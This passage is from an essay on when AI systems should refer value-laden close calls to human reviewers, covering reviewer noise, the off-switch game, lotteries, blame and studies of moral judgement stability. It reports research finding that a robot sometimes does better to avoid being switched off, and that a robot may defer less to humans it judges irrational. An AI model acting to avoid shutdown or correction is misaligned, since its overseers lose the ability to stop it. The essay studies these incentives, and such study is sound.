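Real reviewers do not know *u*. Suppose instead that a reviewer's impression is *u* plus a random error with standard deviation *t*, and that the error has nothing to do with *u*. The reviewer picks whichever option looks better to them and ignores the system's estimate. If *r* is the square root of *s*² + *t*², this reviewer adds

(*s*²/*r*)·φ(*m*/*r*) − |*m*|·Φ(−|*m*|/*r*).

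The table sets *s* to 1 and *t* to √3, or about 1.7, which makes *r* equal to 2. When the system estimates a tie, this noisy reviewer picks the better option two times in three. For comparison, the last two columns show results for an equally noisy reviewer who weights the system's estimate correctly and for a coin flip.

| System's estimate *m* | Perfect reviewer | Noisy, ignores the system | Noisy, weighs in the system's estimate | Coin flip |
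|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.40 | +0.20 | +0.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.20 | −0.01 | +0.04 | −0.25 |
| 1 | +0.08 | −0.13 | under +0.01 | −0.50 |
| 2 | +0.01 | −0.20 | about 0 | −1.00 |

At a tie, noise in the reviewer's judgment halves the benefit of review but leaves it positive. The benefit falls to zero when the system's top-ranked option leads by about half a standard deviation. Once the lead reaches a full standard deviation, a noisy reviewer does harm, because they reverse more good choices than bad ones. This strengthens the case for concentrating review on near ties, since a perfect reviewer would do some good anywhere, but a noisy one helps only where the system's estimates barely separate the options.

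The fourth column shows that the harm comes from ignoring the system, since a reviewer who combined the two sources of information correctly would never make things worse on average. Studies would need to measure whether people can do that and how consistent they are on close calls.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same reasoning to analyze whether an AI would let people switch it off. In the paper's model, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. If the human is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than acting, because the human stops the robot only when the action would be bad for them. Being stopped therefore serves the robot's goal. When the robot's uncertainty follows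 a bell curve, the benefit of waiting equals the perfect reviewer's gain given above.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then let the human make mistakes, mostly when little is at stake, like the noisy reviewer. Waiting becomes less valuable as the human errs more or as the robot becomes surer of its own estimate. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. But if the robot's estimate is exactly zero, waiting is still the best choice, however erratic the human is. That result depends on waiting causing no loss in itself, as in their model.

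They also warn against making a machine more uncertain than the evidence warrants so that it defers more often. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the truth. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, which in a hospital would mean setting *s* too low and flagging almost nothing. An underconfident robot gets little done, and in a hospital it would send doctors far too many flags.

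The game also assumes that the human can see everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and finds that a robot sometimes does better to avoid being switched off, even when the human is perfectly rational. A doctor who knows exactly how a patient feels about strokes and bleeds, but does not know that the drug causes 30 bleeds, could still choose badly. Both games' results apply best to patients deciding for themselves, because each game has only one human, and the robot serves that human's interests. They apply less well to a bail hearing, where the judge decides but the judge's preferences are not the ones that count.

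Medical imaging offers a test with real people, although it concerns facts instead of values. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, prove that the value of consulting a person equals the average loss from sticking with the machine's action after hearing what the person knows. An opinion that improves the prediction without changing the best action therefore has no value. They tested this with 500 chest X-rays, an image classifier and five radiologists. Each radiologist judged five conditions, giving 25 reader-condition pairs.

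When a missed disease and a false alarm counted equally, a reader's opinion tended to improve the decision more on the X-rays where it improved the prediction more, in all 25 pairings. When a false alarm counted five times as much as a missed disease, readers improved the decisions in only 7 of the 25 pairings. Even on the X-rays where reader and machine differed most, the reader's opinion would have changed the action only about 3% of the time.

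The proof applies to anything a reviewer might know, including the right value weight if there is one. The experiment shows that radiologists know things about X-rays, but it doesn't show that they know how bad a false alarm is. Shah and colleagues chose the weights themselves, and their choice largely determined whether the radiologists were worth consulting.

### Subtracting time and delay

A review is worthwhile only if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) makes this comparison for a robot that has just failed at a task. The robot can act on its own diagnosis or ask a human first. The human's answer is right 80% of the time, uninformative 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. If the robot's diagnosis is right 40% of the time, it should ask, because the expected cost is 5.4 for asking and 7.0 for acting. If its diagnosis is right 80% of the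 time, it should act, because the expected cost is 4.8 for asking and 3.0 for acting.

These figures include a penalty of 3 for asking, which means the robot should ask whenever its accuracy is below 59%. The threshold rises to 82% if the penalty is 1 and falls to 24% if it is 6. If the penalty is 10, the robot should never ask. A robot's failure has a cause that someone can find, so the example applies to close calls only if we assume they have a right answer too.

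For the drug, suppose each review takes ten minutes. A perfect reviewer who sees 1,000 patients spends 167 hours and achieves a benefit equivalent to preventing 2.4 bleeds, or one bleed for every 70 hours of work. For the drug that prevents 2 strokes and causes 3 bleeds, the same reviewer needs about 700 hours per bleed. A noisy reviewer of the kind in the table would need twice as many hours per bleed for either drug. Many hospitals might accept 70 hours of work per bleed, but few would accept 700.

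The effort required also depends on why *w* is uncertain. If patients differ in how much they dread a stroke, someone has to ask each of them. But if the same unknown weight is right for everyone, one good answer would settle every case, and asking again for each patient would be a waste.

In some ties, delay is less harmful than it looks. A patient who takes no drug while waiting for a review is trying the "no drug" option for a short time, and that option is as good as the other. Delay is harmful when waiting is worse than both options. For example, a donor liver deteriorates while a committee discusses which of two patients should have it. Wang points out that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous as well as pointless, and expects similar problems in automated trading and some medical and military systems.

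Timing matters within a task too. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) considers AI agents that carry out a task in many steps. A person's help is most useful before the agent does something irreversible, and can become less useful as side effects build up. But an agent that waits may learn whether it needs help. An agent arranging hospital discharges should therefore flag a close call before it gives away the patient's bed, even if a few more steps might have shown that the case was easy.

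### Committing to an option

All these calculations assume that *u* exists and that a reviewer could in principle find it. If the options are on a par, neither is better and there is no *u* to find. A machine that ignored this could misread people's choices. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study a robot that learns what a human wants by watching their choices. A human who cannot rank two options may pick one today and the other tomorrow. The robot takes this inconsistency for irrationality, and in the off-switch game irrationality is a reason to stop deferring, so the robot would become less willing to consult people about the choices they find hardest. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a robot must allow for humans who have no preference between two options.

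Even so, if neither option is better, a reviewer cannot improve the choice by finding the better one, so handing it to a person needs another justification. Chang argues that when the reasons for each option don't settle the choice, people can commit themselves to one, which gives them a new reason to choose it. A machine that reaches a hard choice should therefore stop and wait for a human.

Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, describes someone choosing between careers as an accountant and as a musician, which are on a par. By committing to financial security or to artistic pleasure, the person decides what kind of life to lead, and the choice of career follows. Ordinary decisions involve looking for an answer, as a detective does, but someone making a hard choice is more like an author. Kozlovski grants that an algorithm could easily pick a career,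 but says that anyone who obeyed it would give up the power to shape who they are.

This answers Fredkin well because it separates how much better one option is from how different the options are. Neither career is better, but the person's life will be very different depending on which one is chosen.

Wang agrees that people can resolve hard choices by changing what they want, and that no known AI can change its own objectives in the same way. But Wang rejects the conclusion that machines should always wait for a person, because ordinary software has made such trade-offs for decades without recognising which ones were hard, and people have generally been content with it. Wang also allows picking at random between options on a par in minor choices, while Chang thinks there is always something wrong with doing so.

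The commitment argument is most convincing when the reviewer is the person who will live with the result. A patient who accepts a higher risk of bleeding to worry less about strokes is deciding how to live. But a judge who commits to liberty over public safety in a bail hearing is deciding how the defendant will live, and the defendant is no more the author of that decision than if a machine had made it. If the judge in the next courtroom commits to public safety, two defendants with identical cases will get different results because of the kind of person each judge has chosen to be.

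A relative who decides for an unconscious patient is in a better position than the judge, because the relative can try to continue the commitments the patient has already made. Officials need another source of authority. Kozlovski suggests one by extending the idea to companies and whole societies, which can commit themselves to helping the worst off or those who would benefit most. But a society can make such a commitment only through people with the authority to speak for it, and the commitment would also have to apply to later cases. That makes it much more like a rule than like a judge's decision about one defendant.

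### The right to a human decision

*Bearing the Moral Weight* (Susienka, 2026) gives a reason for human decisions that does apply to officials. When a judge sends someone to prison for life, or an insurer refuses to pay for a life-saving treatment, the person affected deserves a decision from someone who understands what it means for them. Susienka calls this recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people deserve simply as moral agents. An AI system could recommend the right sentence every time and still not provide this respect, because it cannot take responsibility for applying the sentence to a particular defendant. Doctors and judges also have duties to their own patients and defendants, and they do not fulfil those duties by reading out a machine's answer.

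The argument also concerns the people who hand decisions over. Judges who have to apply a harsh law themselves keep asking whether it is a good law. If a machine applies it, fewer people feel responsible for the result, and fewer ask whether the law is good.

The argument also applies to decisions that are not close. A defendant facing life in prison deserves recognition either way, so anyone who accepts the argument should want people to make many more decisions than a system that flags only near ties would send them. The calculation does suggest a reason to begin with near ties, because human decisions there reduce the expected outcome least. When the system's estimate is exactly zero, even a reviewer who does no better than a coin leaves the expected outcome unchanged. The same reviewer lowers it by 0.50 when the favourite leads by one standard deviation. If close choices matter little,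 as Fredkin says, society gives up little by letting people make them.

However, that sum leaves out fairness. Suppose a judge settles every tie in favour of defendants from one ethnic group and against those from another. Because each case was a tie, this does as much good in total as flipping a coin, but the second group has a serious complaint. Being considered as individuals is little comfort to them if the judge is prejudiced.

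### Relief from tragic choices

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, thinks people sometimes have good reason to let a machine decide. A choice is tragic when two obligations conflict, neither outweighs the other, and the person does wrong whichever one they fulfil. A doctor who can save only one of two patients may accept that nobody could have saved both and still feel that they failed the one who died. The philosopher Bernard Williams compared this to a conflict of desires. Someone who wants to visit both Aruba and New York may go to Aruba and still regret missing New York. Conflicting beliefs don't leave this kind of regret, because someone with two beliefs about the date of their wedding can check it and drop the mistaken one.

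People deal with tragic choices by pretending they are not tragic, by passing them to someone else, or by making them and living with the consequences. Passing them to another person only moves the burden. For example, moderators who work for Facebook spare everyone else disturbing posts but have to look at them themselves. A machine could make the choice without suffering. Danaher accepts that nobody would then be responsible for the outcome, but argues that this is sometimes good because people too readily blame those who had no right answer.

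The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that if a hospital's managers let a machine divide up the budget, they are as responsible for the division as if they had made it themselves. Danaher replies that choosing a decision maker is different from making the decision. Two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a disputed field may be right to do so, whatever the arbitrator decides. Danaher adds that the managers should not have been blamed for a tragic outcome in the first place.

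Another objection is that companies will call a choice tragic to escape blame for something they could have avoided. Danaher takes this seriously, and proposes that people openly discuss whether a choice is really tragic before handing it over, and that a social insurance fund could compensate anyone harmed. Open discussion fits badly with Danaher's suggestion that designers could deliberately build a system that hides how it balances the considerations. That suggestion responds to the point that programmers have to state a trade-off exactly to write it into code, which can make the tragedy harder to ignore. But Danaher also says that people should delegate only when they are confident that the machine is reliable and deals with the moral trade-offs involved. It is hard to see how they could be confident of that if the trade-offs are hidden.

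Danaher and Susienka disagree most sharply about the person who loses out. Letting a machine decide relieves the doctor, but it leaves the family of the patient who died with nobody to speak to. A doctor can answer to the family, explaining how the choice was made and acknowledging what they lost, without accepting that it was the wrong choice. That would give the family much of what Susienka asks for while avoiding the unfair blame that worries Danaher. The doctor would still feel the distress, so Danaher's case is strongest where decisions are frequent and harrowing and the person making them adds little, as when doctors have to ration ventilators among similar patients.

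### Lotteries

If two people have equal claims to something that only one can have, a lottery gives each the same chance, and nobody can sway the result through bias or bribery. Danaher discusses an argument by Ronen Perry and Tal Zarsky that institutions should often use lotteries when the interests on both sides seem equally weighty and time is short. The classic case is three sailors on a sinking raft that can carry only two. They can draw lots to decide who goes overboard, so nobody has to judge whose life matters least.

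A lottery also addresses the complaint about the prejudiced judge, because every defendant has the same odds and knows what they are. It loses nothing at an exact tie, but the table shows how fast the loss grows when the system is wrong about the tie or sets too wide a margin for what counts as one. A lottery is therefore easier to justify when the claims are known to be equal than when someone has not worked out which is stronger. Danaher similarly prefers a reasoned decision when the considerations are many and not finely balanced, as when a government divides money between hospitals.

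Lotteries suit some close calls much better than others. They suit a kidney that could go to either of two patients, since both have a claim and one must lose. A patient deciding whether to take the drug isn't competing with anyone, so a coin flip would add no fairness and would stop the patient from choosing which risk to live with. Bail is in between. Releasing half of the borderline defendants at random treats them all alike, but people expect to hear a reason before a court locks them up, and losing a draw doesn't show that the public needs protection from a defendant.

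### Settling the rule in advance

The remaining possibility is for the public, or a body that acts for it, to set the value weight before any case arises. In Wang's example of donor livers, one possible rule ranks patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital. Once policymakers have set the penalty, the rule gives a single ranking for every liver, and no official has to decide how much weight to give regional fairness while an organ is waiting to be transplanted.

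Such a rule treats like cases alike, and people can object to it before it affects them. It also makes better use of fallible judgement. In the earlier example, a noisy reviewer added 0.20 at a tie. If nine equally noisy people judged the weight independently and averaged their answers, they would add about 0.35, close to the perfect reviewer's 0.40. A hospital could not afford nine reviewers for each patient, but a public inquiry could easily consult many more than nine people once. Averaging reduces only independent errors. If everyone shares a misconception, the rule will repeat it in every case until someone changes the rule.

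This proposal works even if the options are on a par and there is no right weight to find. Minsky observes that which side of the road people drive on doesn't matter when there is only one car, but matters a great deal when there are many. Similarly, a society may have no better reason to count a stroke as 1.4 bleeds than as 1.6, but still have a good reason for all its hospitals to use the same figure when they share out a limited budget. A shared figure also lets people who must plan around a decision, such as patients on a waiting list, predict the result.

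Susienka's argument raises a difficulty, because a person sorted by a formula for urgency and distance may feel that nobody looked at them. Some cases also have features that the people who wrote the rule did not foresee. A hospital can partly address both problems by having a person apply the rule, explain it and report cases that it handles badly. Susienka would let public deliberation decide which cases carry a right to a human decision, so the two views overlap more than they seem to. Still, a fixed weight is the wrong tool for a decision that belongs to a single patient. Although the public has an interest in who gets a scarce liver, it should not decide how much a competent adult should fear a stroke.

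A rule also has to settle the disagreement it addresses. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whose work Danaher draws on, points out that the farmers' arbitrator would be no use if he only told them to divide the field fairly, since that was what they could not agree on. A policy that has a system refer close calls to a judge, but gives the judge no guidance on liberty and safety, makes the same mistake, because it leaves each judge to answer a question the public has not answered.

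### Who takes the blame?

That official may then become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, the human nearest a highly automated system can absorb the blame and protect the organisation that built it. According to Danaher, Elish worries that people blame the human user of a self-driving system for a crash even though the user had no say in the system's design. In a 2019 report for the Council of Europe that Susienka quotes, Karen Yeung warns that human supervisors could become "largely totemic humans whose central role becomes soaking up fault".

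The idea comes from cases in which an operator could not have prevented a machine's failure, so it applies to close calls only by analogy. But people who review close calls have particular reason to worry about being blamed. For every 1,000 flagged patients, a doctor who always prescribes the drug will cause 30 bleeds, and one who never prescribes it will allow 20 strokes that it would have prevented. Either policy is defensible, but each will regularly leave some patients worse off than they would have been under the other. Someone looking back at a single bad outcome can easily say the doctor should have chosen differently, especially if the system had flagged the case as needing special care.

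The reviewer also controls very little of what led to the decision. Someone else chose the range of weights, the threshold for a flag, the options on the screen and the number of cases to review per hour. Susienka uses this point to argue that a human signature is not enough, since a reviewer under pressure to agree with the machine is not really taking responsibility for the decision. Even a law requiring human oversight can leave the reviewer in this position if it doesn't give them the time or authority to carry it out.

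This is a reason to match blame to control, which doesn't require removing the reviewer. A doctor can fairly be held responsible for whether they listened to the patient and understood the risks. The hospital should be held responsible for a threshold that gave the doctor sixty close calls in an afternoon, and whoever set the permitted weights should be held responsible for those weights.

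## What counts as a better decision, and how consistent are people on close calls?

To hold a reviewer responsible for deciding well, we need a way to tell good decisions from bad ones. We cannot use accuracy for value-laden close calls, because there is no agreed answer to score against. There are several other tests, but each misses some bad decisions.

### Tests that need no right answer

*Response stability* is how often a person gives the same answer when shown the same case again. A hospital can measure it by disguising a past case and giving it back to the same reviewer. If a doctor prescribes a drug to one patient on Monday and withholds it from an identical patient on Thursday, having learned nothing in between, the two were treated differently for no medical reason. But stable decisions can still be bad. A judge who settles every tie against one ethnic group is stable, and so is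 a judge who detains everyone without reading the files.

Agreement between reviewers has the same weakness as a measure, since colleagues can share a prejudice. It also counts reasonable differences as failures. Suppose one stroke is as bad as *w* major bleeds, and any *w* from 1 to 2 is reasonable. Two doctors can then disagree about the drug that prevents 20 strokes and causes 30 major bleeds without either making a mistake.

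A researcher can also change something that should not matter, such as the order of the cases or the wording of the risks, and see whether the decision changes. This would catch the prejudiced judge if someone thought to change only the defendant's ethnicity, but it would not catch the judge who detains everyone. Someone also has to decide what is irrelevant, and people can disagree about that on moral grounds. For example, some people think a hospital should consider a patient's children when it allocates a kidney, and others disagree.

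When a decision belongs to one patient, the closest we can get to accuracy is a choice that fits that patient's values. If the patient thinks a stroke is as bad as three bleeds, withholding the drug is a mistake. This standard assumes that the patient has a settled view and that asking will reveal it. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians imagined having lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. In all three groups, the appeal of surgery depended substantially on how the researchers presented the results, for example as the chance of living or the chance of dying. The same choice by a doctor could therefore follow a patient's wishes under one wording and go against them under another.

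Another test is whether a different decision would have been better under every reasonable value weight. A single close call can't fail this test, because each option is best under some reasonable weight, but a pair of decisions can. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug to 1,000 patients, preventing 20 strokes and causing 30 bleeds, but withholds it from another 1,000 for whom it would prevent 20 strokes and cause 22 bleeds. The first decision makes sense if *w* is above 1.5, and the second if *w* is below 1.1. Swapping them would prevent the same number of strokes and cause 8 fewer bleeds, which is better whatever *w* is.

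Inconsistent weights can therefore do measurable harm even when no weight is correct. If the two groups of patients differ in ethnicity, the same comparison will reveal a doctor's prejudice. The comparison fails when the two groups face identical risks, because swapping the decisions leaves the totals unchanged.

Finally, a supervisor can examine the reviewer's reasons, such as whether a doctor understood the risks and found out what the patient wanted. This is the most direct check on how someone decided, but a close call has good reasons on both sides, so a doctor who went by mood could defend either answer. People's verdicts can also change when their reasons don't. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The importance they gave to criteria such as originality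 and feasibility barely changed, but their overall ratings were only moderately consistent, with a correlation of 0.59, where 1 means identical scores. The researchers were judging scientific promise, not moral claims, but a doctor with settled priorities could waver in the same way.

### How often people change their answers

Most of the direct evidence concerns the first test. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to take part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of fictional patients and chose which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney. Six of the pairs appeared in every session. The researchers designed three of these to be easy and three to be controversial, and shuffled the layout to make participants less likely to recognise them.

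Response stability here is the share of times a person chose the patient they chose more often. The lowest possible score is therefore 50%, and someone who decided by flipping a fair coin 20 times would score about 59% on average.

In the first study, the 19 participants who answered enough questions scored at least 99% on the easy pairs and between 90% and 95% on the others. Only one of the supposedly controversial pairs really divided them. The second study had 52 such participants, used harder pairs and showed each repeated pair twice per session. In its most evenly split pair, one patient would gain 20 years of life, while the other would gain 10 but had waited longer and had an elderly dependant. The last two columns below are estimates from the published averages and standard deviations.

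| Pair in the second study | Answers favouring the more popular patient | Response stability | Chance that one person, asked twice, gives different answers | Chance that two people give different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three easy pairs | Over 99% | 99.0% to 99.6% | 1% to 2% | 1% to 2% |
| 20 years of life against 25 | 63% | 85.8% | 21% | 47% |
| 10 years of life against 20 | 53% | 86.4% | 20% | 50% |
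| 5 years of life against 10 | 72% | 87.9% | 18% | 40% |

On the controversial pairs, the kidney would go to a different patient about 20% of the time if the same person decided again, and 40% to 50% of the time if someone else decided.

Participants looked less consistent when Boerstler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session and used it to predict that person's choice for every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed 80% of the time on average, while models of different people agreed 73% of the time. This surprisingly small gap understates the real difference, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same person used one session each and so were noisier. Even when the researchers simulated participants who followed a fixed rule perfectly, models from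 separate sessions agreed only 89% of the time.

Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. Participants in the second study had to confirm each choice in a pop-up window, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer on average when they departed from their usual answer (for the most evenly split pair, 13.7 seconds against 9.1). The number of differences between the patients does not explain the changes either, because one easy pair differed on all five features and still had a stability of 99%.

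How close a participant's scores for the two patients were was a better predictor of whether their answer changed. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature and used the weights to score the patients. On the controversial pairs, participants with closer scores changed their answers more often, and the correlation between the score gap and stability was 0.43. A system that flags small score gaps will therefore tend to send people the cases on which their answers are least stable.

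Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. The patients in each pair differed on up to eight features. In two of the six repeated pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. The other four pairs were evenly split, with two or four features on each side. Participants changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time on average, and did so more often on the evenly split pairs. Boerstler and colleagues had estimated how much weight people gave each feature partly from the repeated questions, which could have exaggerated the link between closeness and instability. Keswani and colleagues estimated the weights from only the other questions and still found the link.

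They also found that people who took more features into account were less stable, which makes stability an awkward measure of quality. A reviewer who looks only at a patient's age will hardly ever waver, while one who also considers dependants, waiting time and the chance of rejection will struggle with more close calls.

All these participants were laypeople making hypothetical choices, typically in under ten seconds. A doctor with a real patient and ten minutes to think might be more consistent. But the second study classed pairs as controversial when participants disagreed with each other, and many participants may have found those choices easy. If only the cases that a particular reviewer finds close are flagged, that reviewer's choices could be less stable than the 86% to 88% in the table.

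### Noise or second thoughts?

A changed answer is not always a fault, because we hope people will reconsider their opinions as they think. The four people who changed their opinions in the earlier kidney interviews by Keswani and colleagues did so while talking through the cases.

Response stability cannot distinguish a considered change of mind from noise. Suppose someone chooses patient A in the first five sessions, then reconsiders and chooses patient B in the last five. Their score is 50%, the lowest possible. Someone who alternates between A and B for no reason gets the same score. The order of the answers is more informative than the total, because a considered change should last. Noise should also show up as inconsistent answers when the same question is asked twice in one session.

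Keswani and colleagues looked for such patterns by comparing the stability of people's answers with the stability of the models fitted to each session. The 147 people who were stable on both measures relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered to them or getting tired. Another 153 people were unstable on both measures, and the weight they gave to each feature kept shifting. Fifty-five people had unstable answers but fairly stable models, as one would expect of people with settled values who waver on close cases. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell from choices alone why a person changed, and need to ask people for their reasons.

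Boerstler and colleagues raise a third possibility, that a person who finds two patients equally deserving may just pick one each time. Their choice can then change even though their values haven't, and if the options are tied or on a par, neither choice is a mistake. But the outcome still matters to the patients, and the one who loses could fairly ask why the decision went the other way last week.

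When people change their minds through reflection rather than by chance, they also take on an obligation to reconsider earlier cases. A doctor who decides on Tuesday that strokes are worse than they had thought has a reason to look again at the patients they saw on Monday. If the doctor would not apply the new view to those patients, it is probably not a considered view.

### Does a second option change a doctor's answer?

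Professionals have training and experience that survey participants lack, but some studies suggest that irrelevant features affect them too. The best-known example is *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives* (1995), for which Redelmeier and Shafir sent 287 family physicians in Ontario a description of a patient with osteoarthritis. When the scenario offered one drug, 72% of the physicians prescribed it, but only 53% prescribed either drug when it offered two.

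The share who started no drug therefore rose from 28% to 47%, even though adding a second drug cannot make the first one worse. Redelmeier and Shafir suggest that some physicians recommended neither drug because they found it hard to choose between them. If so, a close call between two treatments affected the decision whether to treat at all. The researchers found similar effects among 352 neurologists and neurosurgeons deciding about carotid artery surgery, and among 41 members of Ontario's parliament deciding about hospital closures. According to the Stanford University News Service, the researchers called the effects "often mild" and expected them mainly when people struggle to choose between conflicting options.

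Later studies have not reproduced the main result. In *Supervision of Students May Protect Academic Physicians from Cognitive Bias*, Roswarski and Murray (2006) gave 192 physicians in Indiana a similar scenario. About the same share prescribed when there was one drug to choose (54.5%) as when there were two (56.0%). Among physicians who did not supervise students, the share who put off prescribing rose from 33% with one drug to 63% with two. Among supervisors it fell from 49% to 37%, a difference that could easily be chance. Splitting a null result into subgroups often produces a pattern like this by chance, so the study is weak evidence that supervising students protects doctors from the bias.

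Altinger, Maher and colleagues, in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* (2025), found the opposite effect in a randomised trial with 402 American physicians. In an updated version of the osteoarthritis scenario, 57.5% chose to try a new drug when the scenario offered one, and 67.8% when it offered two. In a second scenario, a patient with back pain wanted more opioids, and 30.5% of physicians switched to a safer drug when an alert suggested one, compared with 56.4% when it suggested two or more. Altinger and colleagues think a longer list of similar drugs may have acted as an implicit recommendation.

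An increase in prescribing is less clearly irrational than a decrease. A doctor who dislikes the first drug might have a good reason to prescribe the second, but adding a second drug is not a good reason to reject both. Still, the drugs in the trial had similar risks and benefits, so it is hard to believe that a quarter of the physicians needed the extra choice. The studies give little support to the claim that more options make doctors do nothing, but they suggest that whoever writes the list of options can influence a close decision without giving the doctor any new information about the patient.

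### The influence of the previous case

In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) studied whether the order of cases affected 150,357 asylum decisions by 357 American immigration judges. Each court assigns cases to its judges at random, and the judges generally hear them in the order of filing, so a strong claim should not make the next one weaker. Even so, judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it in the previous case.

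The effect grew to 3.3 points when Chen and colleagues left out judges who granted or refused nearly every case, and looked only at consecutive cases heard on the same day that had reached the court by the same route. In that group, judges were 5.5 points less likely to grant asylum after two grants in a row than after two refusals. The effect was also about three times as large when consecutive applicants had the same nationality.

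Chen and colleagues estimate how many decisions this changes. If a judge grants a share *a* of cases, and a previous grant lowers the chance of another by *b*, the share of decisions that come out differently is 2*ba*(1 − *a*). Across all judges, who grant 29% of cases, this is about 0.2% of decisions. In the group with the 3.3-point effect, it is 1.6%. These shares are small, but someone refused asylum because the previous applicant was granted it may face imprisonment or death.

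Asylum decisions have no agreed right answer, so Chen and colleagues also studied two settings where decisions can be checked. In an experiment in India, loan officers reviewed old loan applications in random order, and the researchers knew which loans had been repaid. When officers earned the same amount for approving good and bad loans, approving one application made them 8 percentage points less likely to approve the next. Among officers who did not approve or reject nearly everything, the effect was 23 points, enough to change 9% of their decisions. Paying these officers for accuracy cut the effect to about 5 points.

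In professional baseball, an umpire must judge whether a pitch passed through the strike zone, an area above home plate. Cameras recorded the position of each pitch. For pitches in the same place, umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had just called one. The effect more than doubled near the edge of the zone, where the call is harder.

Chen and colleagues' preferred explanation is the *gambler's fallacy*, the belief that a run of similar results is due to end. Before opening the next file, a judge who has just granted asylum twice may expect the claim to be weak. The alternative is a contrast effect, in which a claim looks weaker because the one before it was strong. The data fit the gambler's fallacy slightly better but cannot rule out a contrast effect.

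Judges who granted or refused nearly every case showed almost no effect of case order. During one four-year period in New York, two judges granted asylum in fewer than 10% of their cases, while three others in the same court granted it in over 80%. Because the court assigned cases at random, differences between applicants are unlikely to explain the gap. These judges would probably look better than their moderate colleagues if they were assessed only on the effect of order. But applicants would still have good reason to worry more about which judge they got than about which cases the judge heard before theirs.

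### A queue made up only of close calls

Flagging close calls would concentrate these problems. Suppose 5% of a doctor's decisions are close calls, with a response stability of 86%, and the rest are easy, with a stability of 99%. The doctor's overall stability is about 98%. If a system takes over the easy cases and flags the others, the doctor's stability falls to 86% even though the doctor has not changed. A hospital that measured its doctors' consistency before installing the system would overestimate how consistent their decisions would be afterwards.

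Order effects could also be worse in a queue of flagged cases, because they were strongest for less obvious calls and for similar cases in quick succession, and the queue would contain plenty of both. The formula for changed decisions gives its highest value when half the decisions go each way, as they might in such a queue. A doctor who knows that every case is nearly balanced may also expect about half to go each way, and so become suspicious after prescribing four times in a row. Nobody has tested whether this happens, and none of the professionals in these studies were reviewing cases that a machine had flagged.

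Paying for accuracy helped the loan officers most, but it isn't possible when there is no right answer. More time and experience might still help, since the order effect was weaker among loan officers who spent longer on a file and among judges with more experience.

Noise in human decisions reduces the benefit of deferring near ties to a reviewer, but does not necessarily eliminate it. The earlier calculation assumed that errors are random and independent. Order effects violate this assumption, because a second reviewer who sees the cases in the same order could repeat the first reviewer's errors.

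### Would a trained system be more consistent?

An obvious response is to let the machine decide after all. A developer could train a system on thousands of human judgements, and if the system applied a fixed formula, it would decide identical cases the same way, regardless of what came before them.

But such a system would still reflect the instability of the judgements, and its users would not see it. In the pair of patients that split Boerstler and colleagues' participants most evenly, 53% of answers favoured the first patient. If the researchers had asked the 52 participants only once, there would have been roughly a one-in-five chance that a majority favoured the second patient. A system trained to follow that majority would then send the kidney to the second patient every time, and nobody using it could tell that the answer had depended on when the survey was done.

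Boerstler and colleagues point out that developers cannot avoid this by leaving out the difficult questions, because answers to close calls show the most about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other. These answers also change most often.

Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict each participant's choices. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people with unstable answers and unstable models than for people whose answers and models were both stable. In three of the four tests, predictions for the unstable group also got worse as time passed after training. Better models would reduce these errors but not eliminate them. If a person departs from their usual answer 14% of the time for no discernible reason, a model that always predicts their usual answer will still be wrong 14% of the time.

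One-off ratings can also make a system seem to have improved. After the first round of ratings, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI system to the researchers' preferences and used it to choose new ideas for the second round. The system agreed better with the first-round ratings, but its apparent gains disappeared once the team corrected for the change in the researchers' ratings of the unchanged idea.

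The reply has limits, because training on many people's answers averages out day-to-day noise, much as a public inquiry would. Boerstler and colleagues accept this, but warn that averaging can hide minority views and doesn't suit a tool meant to reflect one person's values. A developer could show this instability by asking each question several times and recording how the answers split. The system could then report that people favoured the first patient 53% of the time and often changed their minds, instead of presenting that patient as the answer.

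Response stability is also a poor way to compare people with machines, because any fixed formula gets a perfect score, even one that copies a prejudice. Comparing them by the swaps that would help under every reasonable weight is fairer, since both a person and a formula can fail that test.

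## What happens when clinicians are told that a case turns on values?

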